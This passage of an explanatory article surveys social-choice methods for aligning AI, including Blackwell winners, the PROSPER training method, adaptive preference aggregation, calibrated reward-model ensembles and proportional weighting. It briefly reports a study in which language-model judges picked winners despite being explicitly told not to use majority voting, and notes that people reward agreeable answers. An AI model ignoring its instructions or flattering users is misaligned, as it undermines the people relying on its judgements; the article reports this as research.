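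| Quicker | 47% | 76% | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 44% | 32% | 45% | 59% |

Small samples and a change of participants could explain some of these gaps, but probably not those of more than 20 points. A likelier cause is that the mixed cars drew a new policy every 18 time steps, and most recordings lasted 80 steps. People were therefore judging a car that kept changing its style, rather than a lottery that picks one style for the whole journey.

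### Who chooses the target?

Target sets can do everything that weights can. For any set of weights, if the target set consists of all combinations whose weighted sum is at least one half, the Blackwell winner is a maximal lottery for the weighted average of the tables. Target sets can also single out lotteries that weights can't, such as the even lottery in the two-option example. There, unequal weights pick either a or b, and equal weights make every lottery equally good.

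But someone still has to decide how much each criterion matters, because the target and the distance both act like weights. If the minimums in that example are 0.6 for criterion 1 and 0.4 for criterion 2, the Blackwell winner picks option a 70 per cent of the time. If both minimums are one half but a shortfall on criterion 1 counts double, it picks option a two thirds of the time. In the driving study, participants rated the five criteria as almost equally important, while the researchers' targets put more emphasis on collision risk. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether choosing the target could be automated.

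Stating a target at least makes the trade-off visible. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the results of comparing two answers on five criteria. They told the models to withhold a verdict if each answer was better on some criterion, and explicitly banned majority voting. The models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer when the researchers swapped the order, and it was always the answer that won on most criteria. Models that reason before answering almost always obeyed the rule, but reasoning can't determine a trade-off that nobody has specified.

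Pooling everyone's comparisons also hides disagreement about the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues looked at pairs in which one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they judged this by a person's own scores, that person preferred the other answer overall only 0.6 per cent of the time. When they used the average of other people's scores, the figure rose to 28.8 per cent.

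A reasonable target can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose everyone ranks a chatbot's full answer first for helpfulness, a partial answer second and a refusal last, with the reverse order for harmlessness. If the target is one half on both criteria, the Blackwell winner picks the full answer or the refusal with equal probability. The partial answer always loses to the full answer on helpfulness and to the refusal on harmlessness, so giving it any probability reduces the lottery's lowest win rate. This holds even if the partial answer is almost as helpful as the full answer and almost as harmless as the refusal, because win rates don't measure how much better one response is than another.

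### Language models

Few researchers have applied games with several payoffs to language models. The most direct successor is PROSPER, a training method that *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases on the Blackwell winner. Each prompt has its own checklist of criteria, and a second language model judges pairs of responses on each item. The aim is to do as well as possible against the strongest rival on the item where the trained model does worst.

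Nash learning can use self-play, but that isn't enough here because the order of play matters. Training a separate rival would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues penalise the rival for drifting from the original model. A formula then gives the best rival directly, and training repeats three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current model and the original one.
2. Find the checklist item on which the current model does worst, giving extra weight to the original model's strongest responses.
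3. Make responses that do well on that item more likely.

The penalty makes training practical, but the result is robust only against rivals that stay fairly close to the original model.

The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the larger model's scores on two tests in which a language model judges chatbot answers. RLCF is an earlier method that combines the checklist scores in a weighted sum.

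| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one overall judgement | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with separate items | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER did clearly better on Arena-Hard when the checklist items were judged separately rather than in a single overall judgement, but only slightly better on AlpacaEval. Splitting the checklist also made cycles in the judge's preferences less common, but they still occurred on individual items, and better weights can't remove those.

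PROSPER needs no weights, but its results depend heavily on the checklist, which another language model writes. Repeating an item changes nothing, whereas a weighted sum could count it twice. But one badly chosen item can dominate training on a prompt if the model does worst on that item.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, apply target sets to average reward scores instead of win rates. They accept a model if its scores z₁ to zₘ on m goals satisfy

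(α₁z₁ᵖ + … + αₘzₘᵖ)^(1/p) ≥ c

where the α's are weights and c is the required level. If p is 1, the left side is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of p put more emphasis on the weakest score, and in the limit only that score counts. At each step, the direction from the current scores to the nearest point of the target set supplies the weights for an ordinary weighted sum. The method can therefore reach a non-linear target by solving a series of linear problems.

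Each group of users can also have its own target set, and the algorithm can search for a model that meets all of them or comes as close as possible. But because the method starts from reward scores, it can't represent preference cycles on a single goal.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends Nash learning by training a model against several opponents at once, but each comparison still has a single payoff. Paxton lists RLHF with several goals as an application of approachability, but cautions that some applications are much closer to current AI practice than others. Developers who train models on checklists usually weight each item and add up the results, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

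## Can different users be given different winners?

A maximal lottery and a Blackwell winner both give every user the same odds. A music service could instead hold a separate vote within each group of similar listeners, so that different groups get different winners. In *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, Heymann proposes a way to do this when the only information about each user is an embedding.

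### A majority winner for each embedding

Heymann looks for the best *policy*, a rule that assigns an option or a lottery to each embedding. To test a policy, we choose a rival policy that uses the same embeddings, draw a user at random, and ask which policy's choice that user prefers. The best policy is the one whose lowest win rate against any rival is highest:

max over π of min over π′ of P(user u prefers π(φ(u)) to π′(φ(u)))

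Here φ(u) is user u's embedding, π is the policy and π′ is the rival. A tie has to count as half a win. (Heymann's formula counts it as a full win, but then a mixture could score higher than a Condorcet winner.)

The rival can choose differently for each embedding, so the problem splits into a separate contest for each one. The best policy gives users who share an embedding the maximal lottery for their group.

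With only a few groups, a developer could run a separate urn for each, using the procedure by Brandl and Brandt. When nearly every user has a different embedding, this would take far too many urns. Heymann therefore trains one neural network to imitate them all. The network takes an embedding and returns a number of balls for each option, and training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a user at random and use the network to calculate the ball counts for that user's embedding.
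2. Draw two options in proportion to the counts and ask which one the user prefers.
3. Add a ball for the preferred option and remove one for the other. If the counts for A, B and C were 50, 30 and 20 and the user prefers A to B, the target becomes 51, 29 and 20.
4. Adjust the network slightly so that its output moves towards the target.
5. Once in a while, replace a randomly drawn ball with a ball for a randomly chosen option.

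One user's answer also changes the counts for users with similar embeddings. This reduces the number of questions needed if those users have similar tastes, but causes errors if they don't.

As with the original urn, the counts can keep circling if a group's majority preferences form a cycle. Heymann deals with this in a final step called *distillation*, which trains a second network on the proportions recorded throughout the first network's training. The best prediction for each embedding is the average of its recorded proportions, so the swings cancel out.

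### Tests on synthetic users

Heymann tested the method on synthetic users and options placed on a plane, as in the spatial model. The algorithm was given only the grid square that contained each user, so users in the same square shared an embedding but could disagree. For comparison, Heymann used linear programming to find the exact maximal lottery for each square.

In each of five sets of results, the distilled network had a win rate of 0.50 against the exact lotteries. Its win rates against Borda winners were 0.62, 0.78, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.76.

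These results agree with the theory but don't test it very strictly. A win rate of 0.50 doesn't prove that the network found the maximal lottery. In the earlier example with ten people and three songs, always playing song A would also win half the time against the lottery. The lead over Borda is also hard to interpret, because Heymann describes computing Borda winners both for each square and for all users together but doesn't say which the figures use. If every user got the same Borda winner, much of the lead could come from personalisation rather than from the voting rule.

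*Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025) provides a more direct check. Its users vary in three dimensions, but the system can distinguish only two groups. In one group, preferences follow a pattern in which a reward model fails to select the majority's favourite. After training, the network's probabilities matched the theoretical maximal lotteries for both groups.

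Both experiments are small, and Heymann leaves a test at scale to future work. The network needs a separate output for each option, which is impractical for a chatbot's responses, though Heymann suggests a network could generate an option instead. It is unclear what it would mean for the method to generalise well, or how quickly its estimates improve with more data. The method makes little use of collaborative filtering, which could reduce the number of questions. Companies often judge recommender systems by short-term engagement, and Heymann doesn't know whether that goal is compatible with majority preference.

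### Whose majority counts?

The winners also depend on how the embedding groups users. Suppose 45 of 100 listeners prefer jazz and 55 prefer metal, and the service can split them into groups of 60 and 40 by either age or region.

| Grouping | Listeners | Prefer jazz | Prefer metal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 100 | 45 | 55 | Metal |
| Younger | 60 | 35 | 25 | Jazz |
| Older | 40 | 10 | 30 | Metal |
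| North | 60 | 27 | 33 | Metal |
| South | 40 | 18 | 22 | Metal |

If everyone votes together, 55 people get the music they prefer. Grouping by age raises this to 65, but the 25 younger metal fans now hear jazz. Grouping by region changes nothing, although the groups are the same size.

With two options, splitting a group never reduces the number of people who get the one they prefer, but it can change which people do. Condorcet's principle is to follow the majority within each group, but it doesn't specify how to form the groups, so developers who choose an embedding are also choosing whose majority counts. A minority gets its own winner if the embedding separates it from other users, but may lose in every group if its members are scattered across many.

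### What two answers from one person reveal

Developers need to know which tastes exist to judge whether an embedding merges people with very different tastes. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) worked out how much developers can learn about those tastes from one or two comparisons per person in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*.

In one population, half the people want loud music, half want quiet music, and nobody cares about speed. In another, half want fast music, half want slow music, and nobody cares about volume.

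| Answer | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a loud, fast song to a quiet, slow one | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers a loud, slow song to a quiet, fast one | 50% | 50% |
| Gives both of these answers | 50% | 0% |

If each person answers only one question, the populations look identical. Asking more people or using other songs doesn't help, because each type of person has an exact opposite and every question splits each population evenly. Two answers from the same person distinguish the populations, but developers must record that both answers came from one person, and training datasets often leave this out.

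Ge and colleagues assume that people value options by a weighted sum of attributes, and that developers can find a pair of options that differ in any desired direction. They also scale everyone's weights to the same overall length. One comparison per person is then enough to find the population's average weights, and therefore the option with the highest average benefit. If the questions cover all directions equally, the average of the directions a person favours equals that person's own weights multiplied by a known constant. Averaging over everyone then gives the population's average weights.

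This doesn't contradict the proof by Procaccia and colleagues that comparisons can't reliably reveal average rewards. Their result allows any differences in how strongly people feel, whereas the common scale and the weighted sums restrict them.

Under the same conditions, two comparisons per person identify the entire mix of types, given enough people. This also holds if people sometimes answer at random according to a known formula such as Bradley-Terry. Ge and colleagues show that a single question can be enough if people also say whether their preference is strong, though developers must then control both the size and direction of the difference between the options. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a similar result for asking people to pick the best of three options, under different assumptions.

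Knowing the mix of user types doesn't reveal which type a new user belongs to. Identifying the type takes more answers from that user, although *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough when people's tastes vary along a few shared dimensions.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also represent disagreement without identifying anyone's type. In *New Paradigms in Social Choice*, Halpern (2025) argues that a single model has inherent limitations whatever algorithm trains it, and proposes using an *ensemble* of models instead. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) develop this idea by giving each reward model in the ensemble a weight. They call the ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if the weights match people's votes. For example, if 70 per cent of people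 prefer one response to another, the reward models that score it higher should have 70 per cent of the weight.

Unlike a single set of scores, an ensemble of reward models can represent a majority cycle. In Condorcet's three-voter example, three equally weighted models can together reproduce all three majorities if each gives the same ranking as a different voter.

However, the reward models may not correspond to real groups of people, because an ensemble can match every pairwise vote and still be wrong about people's first choices. For example, if half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The pairs would also split evenly if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, but then B would be the first choice of half the population instead of nobody.

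Halpern and colleagues proved that an ensemble can keep the average squared error below ε with a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε, so it doesn't need one per person. Finding a perfect match is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so they build an approximate one. They train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, and readjust the weights after each addition.

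The experiments used four datasets and reward models built from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The benchmark was the lowest error possible for a single reward model that always picks the majority's choice. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this on new prompts in all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

This benchmark is fairly easy to beat. If 75 per cent of people prefer a response, a model that always predicts a vote for it has a squared error of 0.0625 on that pair. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict the 75 per cent exactly. The experiment therefore shows that several rankings represent disagreement better than one, but it doesn't show that ensembles predict votes better than ordinary reward models.

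Developers can train a separate language model on each reward model. They can then show users several answers, pick a model at random according to the weights, or let users choose one. A random pick is similar to a random dictatorship, so it can miss a compromise that is everyone's second choice. Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. But disagreement alone doesn't show whether a view is dangerous or just a harmless minority taste.

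### Personal rewards for shared decisions

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as the moderation rules of an online community or the priorities for allocating donated kidneys. Freedman proposes using personal reward models as voters in such cases:

1. Learn a small number of shared reward functions, and represent each person by a set of weights on them. With six functions, adding a person requires only six numbers.
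2. Choose a jury of these personal reward models. The language model proposes several responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule selects one.
3. Ask new people a few questions from time to time and add them to the pool of jurors, so that the jury keeps up with changing values.

Freedman demonstrated the method with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each person had weights on six moral concerns, including care, equality and authority. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted rewards ordered 86 to 91 per cent of response pairs the same way as the true rewards. Juries of 30 then voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

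Four voting rules produced the same usual winner in seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of the three where the centuries were mixed. When mixed juries judged gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates an option with the fewest first choices, usually selected the response that 16th-century juries preferred, while Borda's and Copeland's rules usually selected the one that 20th-century juries preferred. This is probably because plurality and instant-runoff voting give special importance to first choices, and the 16th-century jurors agreed closely with one another, so their first choices were less divided.

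Freedman chose the moral weights for each century by hand, so the results aren't evidence of real historical opinion. But they show that the voting rule can matter more when a jury is diverse. Recruiting only recent jurors keeps the jury up to date but makes it smaller, so it represents the population less accurately.

### Proportional influence

A shared decision doesn't have to go to the majority every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) is about groups that must choose one set of weights and use it repeatedly to rank new items. In the paper, a rule is called *proportional* if people who make up 40 per cent of the population, for example, agree with at least 40 per cent of its pairwise comparisons in the long run.

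Averaging everyone's weights can fail this test completely. If 60 people want loud songs and 40 want quiet ones with equal strength, the average produces exactly the majority's ranking. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each person's weights as an arrow and use the *angular mean*, the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's arrows. In this example the two groups' arrows are 180 degrees apart, and the angular mean is 72 degrees from the majority's arrow and 108 from the minority's. If the differences between items are equally common in every direction, two arrows x degrees apart rank a share 1 − x/180 of pairs the same way. The majority therefore agrees with 60 per cent of the angular mean's comparisons and the minority with 40 per cent.

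Baharav and colleagues proved that the angular mean is proportional for any number of groups under the same condition about items. But proportional agreement doesn't guarantee proportional benefits. In the example, the angular mean puts a weight of about 0.31 on loudness and 0.95 on an attribute neither group cares about, such as speed. The minority tends to win when two songs differ little in loudness and lose when they differ a lot, so on average it would be better off if a coin toss decided.

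The researchers tested several rules on preferences about food donations, kidney allocation and the Moral Machine's accident dilemmas. People's weights were similar in the original data, and all the rules gave similar results. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only two features from each dataset, chosen to maximise the variation in the angles between people's weights. The table shows the approximate share of comparisons on which each rule matched the preferences of the person it matched least often. Proportional Sequential Borda ranks each batch of items separately, without fixed weights, and reduces people's influence as items they support are chosen.

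| Data | People | Proportional share | Average weights | Angular mean | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 19 | 5.3% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Moral Machine | 137 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 22% |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 19% |

The angular mean meets its target in all three cases, but the target for one person among 404 is very low. That person can receive more than their proportional share of influence over kidney allocation and still disagree with 99 per cent of the comparisons. A rule that ranks each batch separately protects such people much better, although a fixed set of weights is easier to publish and explain.

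### Limits on personalisation

Giving people what they prefer can also narrow what they see. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models could reinforce people's existing views, and they cite calls to limit personalisation. The work on calibrated ensembles gives this as a reason to use only a few reward models. But using few models doesn't help someone who always chooses the same one. Showing answers from several models would do more to broaden what that person sees, even if they like some of the answers less.

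Giving different users different winners is riskier for factual questions than for songs. Condorcet's argument about juries suggests that splitting up the voters can make factual answers worse, because the majority in a small group is right less often than the majority in a large one. But when most people share a misconception, a vote could reward the wrong answer however large the group is. For example, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out in *Position* that typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated.

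Kazeev and Phan argue that all AI models should meet a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, a model should be as competent as possible, and users could choose its language, tone and approach to legitimate trade-offs. For example, it could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They point out that people say they want honest and accurate AI but often reward answers that agree with them.

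A fixed standard would also protect people who have no vote. Helping a user commit fraud or bribery harms other people, who may not belong to the user's group or even use the system. Dividing users into finer groups can't solve this problem. Including the affected people in a jury could help, but only if developers can identify them and the jury gives their interests enough weight.

The case for a common standard is strongest for accuracy, because evidence can often settle factual disputes. Lawfulness is harder to defend, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Kazeev and Phan reply that they are defending predictable, impartial rules rather than every existing law. They accept that a model may have to omit information when the law requires it, and say the developer should disclose the omission where possible. They conclude that if a government requires a model to make false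 claims, the developer must either obey or leave the market.
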